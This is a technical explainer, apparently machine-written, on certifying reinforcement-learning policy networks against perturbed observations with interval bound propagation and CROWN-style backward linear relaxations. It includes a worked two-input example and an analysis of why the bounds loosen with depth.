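# Interval bound propagation with a backward linear relaxation pass for bounding continuous-action policy networks

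## Policy networks, perturbed observations and the bounds one wants

Interval bound propagation with a backward linear relaxation pass computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's output when its input may be slightly wrong. Most papers call it CROWN-IBP or IBP+backward. Researchers developed it while working on image classifiers, and since 2020 they have also applied it to reinforcement learning, where a network turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. There it gives lower and upper limits on each command that hold for every reading error up to a chosen size.

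### The agent and its policy network

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment. At every time step, the environment has a state s. The agent picks an action a and receives a reward, a single number, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. This is a Markov decision process, which also includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, π. Training aims to find a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible, on average, over an episode (one run from a starting state until the task ends). A policy network is a neural network that computes the policy.

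The example throughout is the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a simulated walking robot. It is a flat, two-legged figure with a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. Its observation has 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of six joints, and nine velocities. An action is six torques, one per joint, each between −1 and 1. At every step the robot earns a point for staying upright and more for moving forward, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends early if the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian. Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, or eight seconds.

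Torques are continuous, but the deep Q network (DQN), which made deep reinforcement learning famous on Atari games, scores each move in a short list and takes the best. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) points out that one could still use this method by dividing a continuous action into levels. But ten levels for each of six joints already make a million actions. The paper instead proposes deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy network and maps the state directly to one action, while the critic estimates how good that action is (*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, 2025).

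Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the other common algorithm, uses a random policy. The network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over torques, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. The spread is usually a separate set of numbers that does not depend on the state, an assumption that *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) still makes for its Gaussian policies. Bounds on the network's output are therefore bounds on the mean. An error in the observation can shift the distribution but cannot widen it, and an individual draw can still land outside the bounds. This matters less in practice because agents usually follow the random policy only during training and act deterministically afterwards, as Liang, Sun and colleagues note in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022).

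### What the perturbation may change

So far the agent has observed the true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In its state-adversarial Markov decision process, an adversary replaces the observed state s at each step with some ŝ from an allowed set B(s). The agent takes the action π(ŝ), but the environment moves on from the true s. If the walker's knee is bent by 0.3 radians and the sensor reads 0.32, the policy receives 0.32 but the next state depends on 0.3. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car's GPS, whose noise does not move the car. A guarantee that holds for the worst ŝ in B(s) also covers any ordinary sensor error that stays within B(s).

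"Robust reinforcement learning" can also refer to robust Markov decision processes, where the agent observes the true state but the environment varies. For instance, a robot's leg may be heavier or the floor more slippery. The bounds described here do not protect against these changes.

B(s) is usually a box, ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε, in which each coordinate of the observation may change by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Since the raw coordinates mix metres, radians and radians per second, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first divided each one by its standard deviation, which for DDPG they computed from data gathered with an ordinary, unattacked policy. Their radii range from 0.05 for the walker to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm. At 0.05, each of the walker's 17 readings may be off by only a twentieth of its standard deviation, yet the strongest of five attacks at this radius cut the average episode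 reward of an ordinary PPO walker from about 4,620 to 914.

Not all such losses are caused by the network. Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world in which the agent used a lookup table instead of a network, and an adversary that shifted the observed position by one cell could still repeatedly drive it into a trap. A policy that passes close to traps is fragile even if its network behaves smoothly. Bounds on a single action capture only part of this danger, because they measure how strongly the network reacts to an error and not how close the policy passes to traps.

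Using one ε for every coordinate is convenient but not a very good model of a sensor. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error to one coordinate at a time for a PPO policy on Hopper, which is similar to the walker but has one leg. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity cut the reward from 3,548 to 415, while the same error in the torso's angle left it at 3,584. They also object that researchers tend to pick ε by trial, without linking it directly to the loss in performance. Published results nearly always use a uniform ε, although the bounding method does not need one, because its first step takes a separate lower and upper limit for each coordinate.

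### The reachable action set and the box around it

Fix one true state s and a radius ε. The reachable action set is the collection of all actions that the policy outputs for some allowed ŝ. Liang and colleagues write it as

A_adv(s, π) = { a : there is an ŝ in B(s) with π(ŝ) = a }.

For the walker this is a region in a six-dimensional space of torques. The input region is a tidy box, but each layer of the network bends it, and Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, illustrate how it can arrive at the output as a complicated shape with dents. Nobody wants to store such a shape. One asks instead for two numbers per torque, a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, such that

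lᵢ(s) ≤ πᵢ(ŝ) ≤ uᵢ(s) for every ŝ in B(s).

The limits form a box that encloses the reachable action set. The box also gives an upper bound on the total change in the action, ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖, if a single number is more useful.

A bound is sound if no allowed perturbation can push the action past it, and tighter the closer it lies to the true extreme value. These properties are separate. For example, Walker torques lie between −1 and 1 whatever the policy does, so −1 and 1 are sound but useless bounds.

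Even the tightest possible box can contain actions that the policy cannot output. Suppose that two torques are always equal and that both range from 0.1 to 0.3 over the allowed perturbations. The reachable action set is then a diagonal line segment, but its box is a square that includes the unreachable action (0.1, 0.3). Better bounding of each coordinate cannot remove this slack, because it comes from describing the set by its coordinate-wise limits. The slack does not affect the range of a single torque, such as the left knee's, but it can make a worst-case estimate over whole actions too pessimistic.

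### Searching from inside, enclosing from outside

The obvious way to find the largest torque that any allowed perturbation can produce at the left knee is to start at s, follow the gradient of the torque uphill within the box, and repeat from several starting points. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers, works this way. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient step. They needed the noise because they were maximizing the size of the change in the action. That change is zero at ŝ = s, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and plain gradient ascent would never leave the starting point.

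Every value that a search returns is one that the policy outputs for some allowed ŝ, so the true maximum is at least that large. We cannot tell from the search how much larger it might be, because the search visits only a few points of a 17-dimensional box and the policy's output has many local peaks there. Gowal and colleagues give an example from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. An attack with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts failed to change the label of an "eight", but exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network label it a "two". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that a failed attack does not rule out a harmful perturbation.

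A relaxation bounds the maximum from above. The network can be written as constraints that set each neuron's input to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and its output to the activation function applied to that input. The weighted sums are easy to optimise over, but the activation equalities are hard, so a relaxation replaces each equality with a weaker constraint, for example that the output lies between two straight lines. The weaker constraints allow every computation the network can perform, along with many it cannot. The maximum over this larger set is at least as large as the true maximum, so it is a sound upper bound. It may occur at a computation the network cannot perform, and then the bound is loose.

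If a search finds a torque of 0.55 and a relaxation gives 0.80, the true maximum lies somewhere between them. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured this kind of gap on ten handwritten digits. For the smallest perturbation that changes the label, a search gives an upper bound and a relaxation gives a lower bound. The upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the lower bound for networks with ordinary or attack-based training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained using a relaxation. Looseness therefore depends partly on the network, which is one reason to use the bounds in training.

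The same uncertainty applies to policy networks. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that for DDPG policies with no robust training, the guaranteed range of each action usually had a width close to 2, the full width of the interval from −1 to 1, even with a much tighter method than plain interval propagation. A range that wide may mean that the policy's actions really do change that much when its observations are perturbed, or that the relaxation is too loose to give a useful bound.

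### Why not compute the exact extremes?

For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, an exact answer can be computed in principle. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy to maximise, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP. Their solver considerably reduces the number of cases, but it can still take several hours for one input of a network with 300 neurons, according to Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*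 that even approximating the smallest harmful perturbation to within a factor of about ln n is hard in the worst case, at least when a perturbation is measured by the sum of its absolute coordinate changes.

These are worst-case results, and policy networks are small. The PPO walker of Zhang and colleagues (2020) has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so an exact check of a handful of observations might well be feasible. Training would require many more checks. Their walker trained for two million steps and used each observation in ten optimisation passes, so bounding the network's output for every observation in every pass would take 20 million bounds. At one second each, computed one after another, they would take about 230 days.

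### How discrete actions differ

When an agent chooses from a finite list of actions, a perturbation either changes its choice or does not. A DQN agent takes the action a* with the highest score Q(s, a), so it is enough to show that a* still scores highest under every allowed perturbation. To do this, one computes an upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) for every other action a, over all allowed perturbed observations ŝ. If none of these bounds is above zero, no allowed perturbation can change the action, so the reward and transition at that step do not change either. After robust training, Zhang and colleagues (2020) certified every action in their Pong test episodes this way for pixel errors of up to 1/255, which also certified the final score from those starting conditions. In RoadRunner they could certify 47.5% of actions.

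A continuous-action policy has no top-scoring action whose margin over the others could be preserved. Almost any change in the observation changes the torques slightly, so there is little hope of proving that the action stays the same. The guarantee must instead bound the action, for example by giving lower and upper limits on the left knee's torque. These limits cover only one step. A slightly different torque leads to a slightly different next state, so the guarantee does not carry over to the episode's reward.

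### From image classifiers to policies

The two halves of the method appeared separately in 2018. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers with interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron forward through the network and takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. The intervals can be very loose for an arbitrary network, but careful training made them tight enough to be useful. Zhang and colleagues published CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two lines and carries the resulting linear bounds back to the input. It handles tanh and sigmoid units as well as ReLUs, which is useful in control, where tanh is common.

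Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined IBP and CROWN in CROWN-IBP, which computes interval bounds in a forward pass and CROWN's linear bounds in a backward pass. On handwritten digits with pixel perturbations of up to 0.3, this reduced the verified error, the share of test images without a guarantee of the correct label, to 7.02%, compared with 8.55% for IBP alone. Each new network architecture needed its own derivation and code until *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that derives such bounds automatically for general PyTorch models, much as PyTorch derives gradients.

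In 2020, Zhang and colleagues became the first to use the method on policy networks, calling auto_LiRPA during PPO and DDPG training to limit the change in the action. In 2022, Liang and colleagues used the same library to bound the set of reachable actions with a box, then searched that box for the action with the worst long-term consequences.

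## Interval bound propagation, step by step

The forward pass of CROWN-IBP computes a box for each layer in turn. The last box already bounds each torque, but the backward pass needs the hidden layers' pre-activation bounds, which are the limits on each neuron's value just before its activation function.

### The rules for one layer

One can describe a box by its lower and upper bounds, l and u, or by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. At the input, c is the true observation s and every entry of r is ε.

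An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. For such a layer, Gowal and colleagues use the rule

c becomes Wc + b, and r becomes |W|r,

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The centre goes through the layer like any ordinary input. For the radius, suppose a neuron adds three times one input to minus twice another, and each input may move by 0.1. The sum rises furthest when the first input goes up and the second goes down, by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The sign of a weight determines which way its input has to move but has no effect on how far the sum can go, so only |W| matters.

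For an increasing activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, one applies the function to both ends of the interval, because its output is lowest at l and highest at u. ReLU turns [−0.4, 0.4] into [0, 0.4], and tanh turns [0.8, 1.6] into about [0.66, 0.92]. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, falls slightly before it rises, so one also has to check its turning point, which still takes little computation.

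### Why the result is sound

Each rule returns a box that contains the layer's output for every point in the previous box. The input box contains every allowed observation ŝ, so the first layer's box contains that layer's values at ŝ, the second layer's box contains the second layer's values, and so on up to the action. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) state this result in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* for every ReLU network, which they build from elementary steps such as copying a value, scaling it and adding two values.

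The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) handles this with a library that rounds results outwards, so that the interval still contains the exact answer. The policy network that runs on the robot also rounds, and its result depends on the order of its additions. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, so adding 1 twice has no effect, whereas summing the two 1s first and then adding 2 does. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that interval arithmetic covers the rounded result if the network adds in the same order as the bound computation, and gives examples where a different order produces a result outside the interval. For a small policy network, the discrepancy should usually be tiny compared with the width of the bounds, but it matters if the bounds only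 just satisfy a limit.

### A worked example

Consider a policy with two observed numbers, x₁ and x₂, and one action:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)
- action = g₁ + ½g₂

The true observation is (1, 0) and ε is 0.1, so x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1].

In the first layer, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have centre 1 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Both ranges are [0.8, 1.2], and ReLU leaves them unchanged because they are positive.

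In the second layer, h₁ − h₂ has centre 0 and h₁ + h₂ has centre 2. Both have radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which gives [−0.4, 0.4] and [1.6, 2.4]. ReLU cuts the first range to [0, 0.4] and leaves the second unchanged.

The action is therefore at least 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 and at most 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6.

The network is small enough to find the true range by hand. Since x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are positive for every allowed observation, the first two ReLUs do nothing. Then h₁ − h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. The second of these is always positive, so g₂ = 2x₁ and

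action = ReLU(2x₂) + x₁.

This is smallest when x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ is zero or negative, which gives 0.9. It is largest when x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.1, which gives 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.3.

| Quantity | IBP range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| x₁ − x₂ | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| h₁ − h₂ | [−0.4, 0.4] | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| h₁ + h₂ | [1.6, 2.4] | [1.8, 2.2] |
| action | [0.8, 1.6] | [0.9, 1.3] |

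The IBP range of the action is twice as wide as the true one. All of the error enters at the second layer. Starting the last step from the true ranges of h₁ − h₂ and h₁ + h₂ would give exactly the true range, [0.9, 1.3].

### The lost dependence between neurons

For h₁ − h₂ to reach 0.4, h₁ would have to be 1.2, which requires x₁ = 1.1, while h₂ is 0.8, which requires x₁ = 0.9. Both neurons depend on the same x₁ and rise by the same amount when it rises, so their difference does not change. The intervals [0.8, 1.2] and [0.8, 1.2] don't capture this dependence, and the second layer's rule treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently.

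In the plane of h₁ and h₂, the reachable points form a diamond with corners at (1.2, 1.0), (1.0, 1.2), (0.8, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.8). The IBP box around it has twice the area, and the box's corners, which give the extreme sums and differences, are unreachable. Interval analysts call this the wrapping effect. Each step encloses a tilted shape in an upright box, and the next step must treat the whole box as reachable. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in neural networks, where a box admits neuron values that are each possible but cannot occur together.

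IBP's pre-activation bounds are exact for every neuron in the first hidden layer, because each coordinate of the observation can vary independently within the input box and appears only once in a neuron's weighted sum. Setting every coordinate with a positive weight to its upper end and every coordinate with a negative weight to its lower end gives an allowed observation, so the neuron attains its upper limit. For a walker policy with two hidden layers, the bounds can therefore be loose only at the second hidden layer and the output.

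### When cancellation makes IBP loose

Without the ReLUs, two layers W₁ and W₂ amount to a single matrix W₂W₁. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare the two ways of computing the output radius. The true radius is |W₂W₁|ε, because one can multiply the matrices first and then remove the minus signs. IBP removes the signs first and gets |W₂||W₁|ε. In the example,

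W₂W₁ = [0 2; 2 0], while |W₂||W₁| = [2 2; 2 2],

where a semicolon separates the rows. The zeros are the cancelled terms. The input x₁ reaches h₁ − h₂ along two paths, through h₁ with weight +1 and through h₂ with weight −1. The true effect is zero, but IBP counts both paths at full size.

Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network on every input box if and only if, for each input and output, the products of the weights along all paths between them have the same sign, ignoring zeros. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, as do some others. The condition is strict. If W₂W₁ is a 64-by-64 matrix and neither W₁ nor W₂ contains a zero, one can freely choose the signs of only 127 of the product's 4,096 entries, and these determine the rest.

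IBP's looseness depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Near (1, 0), the example policy computes ReLU(2x₂) + x₁. Another network could compute x₁ and 2x₂ in its first layer, apply ReLU to both, and add the results. It gives the same action for every allowed observation, but IBP bounds the two ReLU outputs by [0.9, 1.1] and [0, 0.2], which add up to the true range [0.9, 1.3].

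### How the looseness grows with depth

Suppose each layer has 64 neurons and independent Gaussian weights with mean 0 and variance 1/64, a scale that keeps ordinary signals at about the same size from one linear layer to the next. The average absolute weight is then √(2/π)/8, or about 0.1. Each neuron adds up 64 weighted inputs, so at every layer IBP makes the intervals about 64 × 0.1 = 6.4 times as wide as those of the layer before.

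The true radius hardly grows after the first layer. Each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of 64 products, about half of them negative, so the products mostly cancel. The entries of W₂W₁ again have variance 1/64, so two layers together widen the input box by a factor of about 6.4, about the same as one layer. For longer products, the factor is slightly smaller.

| Linear layers | Average IBP radius | Average true radius | IBP radius ÷ true radius |
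|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4ε | 6.4ε | 1 |
| 2 | 41ε | 6.4ε | 6.4 |
| 3 | 260ε | 6.3ε | 41 |
| 4 | 1,660ε | 6.3ε | 263 |

A walker policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has three affine layers. If it were linear and had random weights, IBP's bounds on its torques would be about 41 times as wide as the exact bounds.

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by the IBP radius, so 1 is exact and values near 0 are very loose. For two random linear layers with d neurons between them, they derive an expected tightness of

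√π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. This equals 0.156 at d = 64, or one part in 6.4, and 0.056 at d = 500. It falls roughly as 1/√d, so quadrupling the width halves the tightness. Depth does more damage, because tightness falls exponentially with the number of layers. ReLUs soften the effect a little. For wide two-layer networks they raise the expected tightness by a factor of about √2.

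Smaller initial weights make the intervals narrower but no less loose. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculate that in a random ReLU network the interval width grows at each layer by a factor of n/2 times the average absolute weight, where n is the number of inputs per neuron. With a common initialisation, this factor reaches 45 in a layer with 32,768 inputs. They reduce it to 1 by drawing the weights with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which stops the bounds from exploding at the start of training. For n = 64, this standard deviation is 0.039, about a third of the 0.125 used above. The bounds remain equally loose because, as Mao and colleagues point out, scaling the weights shrinks the true range by the same factor.

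The gap can keep growing even when the true range stays bounded. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, study networks that repeatedly apply a layer to an internal state, as a policy with memory would. In one example, each step replaces two state variables with 0.6 times their sum and 0.6 times their difference, then adds a disturbance of at most ε/2 to each. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero because the map rotates and shrinks it. The IBP radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1), which is about 93ε at step 20 and grows without limit. Xie and Alanwar also prove when IBP bounds stay exact over repeated linear steps. As in the two-layer case, there must be no cancellation, which holds if all the matrices are diagonal or have no negative entries.

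### Limits that hold for every network

The example policy has a rewired version with exact intervals, but not every policy does. Mirman and colleagues prove this with a classifier of three points on a line, where −2 and 2 have a negative label and 0 has a positive one. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can give the correct sign at every distance below 1 from each point, but IBP cannot prove this for all those distances with a ReLU network of any size or shape. By continuity, a network with the correct signs must output zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at two inputs, IBP's bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. Here, the bounds include zero on an interval where the true output is always positive.

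The same reasoning applies to a torque that rises and then falls as one sensor reading increases. The torque takes the same value at one reading on the way up and another on the way down, so IBP's lower limit must be too low on some range between those two readings. If the torque only rises as the reading increases, a network can exist for which IBP's limits are exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, construct such a network for every increasing function of one variable that consists of finitely many straight pieces.

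With two or more readings, some increasing functions cannot be computed by any finite ReLU network on which IBP is exact for every box. Baader and colleagues prove this for max(x, y). The usual network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, IBP bounds x − y by [−1, 1] and the result by [0, 2], although the maximum of x and y cannot exceed 1. Switching to linear bounds does not remove this limit, because the theorem covers every relaxation that treats one neuron at a time, including the one in CROWN. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends the result to relaxations that treat all the neurons of a layer together. These are also inexact on some networks, and their error can be arbitrarily large.

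These theorems rule out exact bounds but not nearly exact ones. Baader and colleagues recall an earlier result that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any positive error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds within that error of the true range. The impossibility also depends on real-number arithmetic. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove that for any target function rounded to floating-point numbers, some floating-point network has interval bounds exactly equal to the smallest and largest values of that function on every box within [−1, 1]ᵈ. Good IBP bounds are therefore possible in principle, but these proofs only show that specially constructed networks exist and give no reason to expect tight bounds from a policy after ordinary training.

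### Why training with IBP tightens the bounds

The bounds become tight if the training loss includes them. In IBP training, the loss depends on the worst end of each output interval, so gradient descent tends to narrow the intervals. Two paths that cancel each other contribute nothing to the output but add their full size to the interval, so shrinking them narrows the interval without changing the function. Training can also narrow the intervals by switching neurons off. If the upper end of a ReLU's pre-activation range is at or below zero, its output is exactly zero and its interval has no width. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training favours such dead neurons, which can reduce the network's capacity.

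Mao and colleagues measured the effect on a four-layer image classifier. Exact ranges for ReLU networks take too much computation, so they compared how fast the true and the IBP ranges start to grow as ε increases from zero.

| Training | ε | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On perturbed images found by PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| With IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% |
| On perturbed images found by PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% |
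| With IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% |

When the network was trained on perturbed images, IBP's bounds were still about 140 to 1,000 times too wide. Training with IBP made them nearly exact but lowered the network's accuracy by 18 to 27 percentage points. Part of this drop probably comes from the sign condition, since a network with few cancelling paths can represent fewer functions.

Gowal and colleagues checked the bounds against a solver that needs far more computation but finds the verified error almost exactly. For their IBP-trained digit classifier with pixel perturbations of up to 0.3, IBP alone gave a verified error of 8.21% and the solver gave 8.05%. The gap was larger for colour images at ε = 2/255, where the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%. Training at a small radius does less to tighten the intervals, which is consistent with the lower tightness that Mao and colleagues measured at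 small radii.

All these measurements come from image classifiers. Policy networks are usually much shallower, which gives the intervals fewer layers in which to widen, but if a policy's training loss never included interval widths, nothing in training specifically discouraged cancelling paths. Such a network needs a bounding method that retains the cancellation. Jafarpour, Coogan and Harapanahalli (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, note that IBP is the special case of CROWN in which both lines around each activation function are flat. A flat line gives a neuron's limits but not which inputs affect it. With sloped lines, the bounds on h₁ and h₂ would still contain x₁, and subtracting one from the other would remove it.

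## The backward pass with linear relaxations

The backward pass encloses every activation function between two straight lines, then uses those lines to write each torque's bounds as linear functions of the observation. Full CROWN also uses this procedure to find the pre-activation bounds of the hidden layers, while CROWN-IBP takes those bounds from the interval pass.

Linear bounds suit the backward pass because, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* points out, a linear combination of them is also linear. The bound therefore keeps the same form through any number of layers. CROWN also allows quadratic bounds, but substituting one quadratic into another gives a polynomial of degree four, and Zhang and colleagues (2018) use quadratic bounds only for the last hidden layer.

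### Two lines around a ReLU

Let z be a neuron's pre-activation value and [l, u] its range from the forward pass. If l is at least zero, the ReLU outputs z, and if u is at most zero, it outputs 0. Both are already straight lines over the range, so nothing is lost. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable. Its graph has a corner at zero, and it needs a linear relaxation, meaning one line above the graph and another below it:

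αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). This is the tightest choice, because any valid upper line must be at least as high as the ReLU at both ends of the range and so cannot be lower than the chord between them. For the range [−0.4, 0.4], the chord is 0.5z + 0.2.

No single lower line is best for every z. With α = 0, the line matches the ReLU for negative z but stays at zero while the ReLU rises for positive z. With α = 1, it matches for positive z but falls below the ReLU for negative z. Any slope in between is also valid but has some error on both sides.

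### Choosing the lower slope

Zhang and colleagues (2018) choose the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is ½αl² on the negative side and ½(1 − α)u² on the positive side, so the total is

½[αl² + (1 − α)u²].

The total changes linearly with α, so it is smallest at an endpoint, α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 if u is smaller.

Fast-Lin, an earlier method by Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the chord, so the two lines are parallel. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods by the largest ε at which each could guarantee an image's label. On average, this ε was 21% larger with the area rule than with Fast-Lin for a four-layer network and 26% larger for a seven-layer one, both with 1,024 neurons per layer.

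When u equals |l|, every slope gives the same area, so the rule does not determine α. The 2018 paper then sets α = 1, while the CROWN-IBP paper by Zhang and colleagues (2019) sets α = 0. The example network has such a tie, and the choice changes its lower limit from 0.9 to 0.7.

The area rule is a rule of thumb, because it measures the error at one neuron and ignores how later layers use that neuron's output. A linear program could keep both lower lines, 0 and z, and use whichever is higher at each point. CROWN must use a single lower line for each neuron, and *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* describes it as a greedy way of solving that program. Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the slope can differ between torques and between a torque's upper and lower limits. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that gradient ascent can also search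 for better slopes.

### Chords and tangents for tanh

The tanh function curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Where a function curves downwards, every chord lies below it and every tangent lies above it. Where it curves upwards, the reverse holds. Zhang and colleagues (2018) use rules based on these facts to set linear bounds for tanh, and also for the sigmoid and arctan functions, which have the same general shape.

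| Pre-activation range | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | Chord | Tangent at any point in the range |
| u ≤ 0 | Tangent at any point in the range | Chord |
| l < 0 < u | Line through the right end that touches the curve at some d ≤ 0 | Line through the left end that touches the curve at some d ≥ 0 |

For a tanh neuron with input range [0.8, 1.6], the lower bound is the chord, which rises from 0.66 to 0.92, and the upper bound is the tangent at the midpoint, 1.2. At that point, the tangent is about 0.04 above the chord. IBP's upper and lower bounds for the same neuron are 0.26 apart.

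A range that includes zero needs more care. Over [−1, 1], the chord is above the curve on the left and below it on the right, so it is not a valid bound on either side. For the upper line, one starts at the left end of the curve and finds the point d where a line from there just touches the curve:

(tanh d − tanh l)/(d − l) = 1 − tanh² d.

The left side is the slope of the line from l to d, and the right side is the slope of tanh at d. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes the same condition as a tangent that coincides with the chord to its own point of contact. The equation has no closed-form solution, but binary search finds d quickly. For l = −1, it gives d ≈ 0.46 and a slope of about 0.82. The equation does not depend on u. If u is smaller than d, the interval ends before the touching point, and the ordinary chord is valid and tighter. The same procedure, starting from the right end,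 gives the lower line.

Other activation functions need their own rules. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives one for the sine function, which appears in many models of physical systems. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids deriving rules by hand. It fixes a line's slope, then shifts the line up or down until it is a valid bound over the whole range. The method needs only a limit on how fast the function can change or a list of its critical points.

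### Why the pre-activation range matters

The chord above an unstable ReLU is furthest from it at z = 0, where the gap is

u|l|/(u + |l|).

Moving either end of the range towards zero makes this gap smaller. If one end reaches zero, the neuron becomes stable and the gap disappears. In the example network, IBP gives h₁ − h₂ the range [−0.4, 0.4], so the gap is 0.2. The true range is [−0.2, 0.2], which would give a gap of 0.1.

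For tanh the gain is larger. At the midpoint of [0.8, 1.6], the chord is 0.041 below the curve. Over [1.0, 1.4], which has the same midpoint and half the width, the gap is 0.010, about a quarter as large, because a smooth curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter range.

IBP's looseness affects the hybrid through these ranges. The forward pass supplies l and u for each hidden neuron, and the backward pass uses them only to draw the lines that bound the ReLU. A range that is too wide raises the chord and can make a stable neuron look unstable. For example, if a neuron's true range is [0.1, 0.5] but IBP gives [−0.1, 0.7], the backward pass relaxes a ReLU that is linear for every allowed observation.

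### Substituting back to the observation

The policy has L affine layers. Layer k has pre-activation values z[k] and post-activation outputs h[k]. The perturbed observation is h[0], and the action is z[L].

The backward pass starts with the trivial bound that the action is at most 1 times itself plus 0. For the walker's six torques, the coefficients form a 6-by-6 identity matrix, with one row per torque. The pass then rewrites the right-hand side in terms of earlier and earlier layers.

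An affine layer needs no approximation. The backward pass substitutes z[k] = W[k]h[k−1] + b[k] into the bound, which multiplies the coefficients of z[k] by W[k] and adds the product of those coefficients and b[k] to the constant. Multiplying by W[k] sums the signed contributions from different paths through the network, so they can cancel before any absolute values are taken.

At an activation function, the sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which line to use. Suppose the current upper bound on a torque contains 3h₁ − 2h₂. The term 3h₁ is at most three times the upper line of h₁. The term −2h₂ is largest when h₂ is smallest, so it is at most −2 times the lower line of h₂. For a lower bound on the torque, the choices are reversed. A neuron's coefficient can have different signs for different torques, so the same neuron can contribute its upper line to one torque's bound and its lower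 line to another's.

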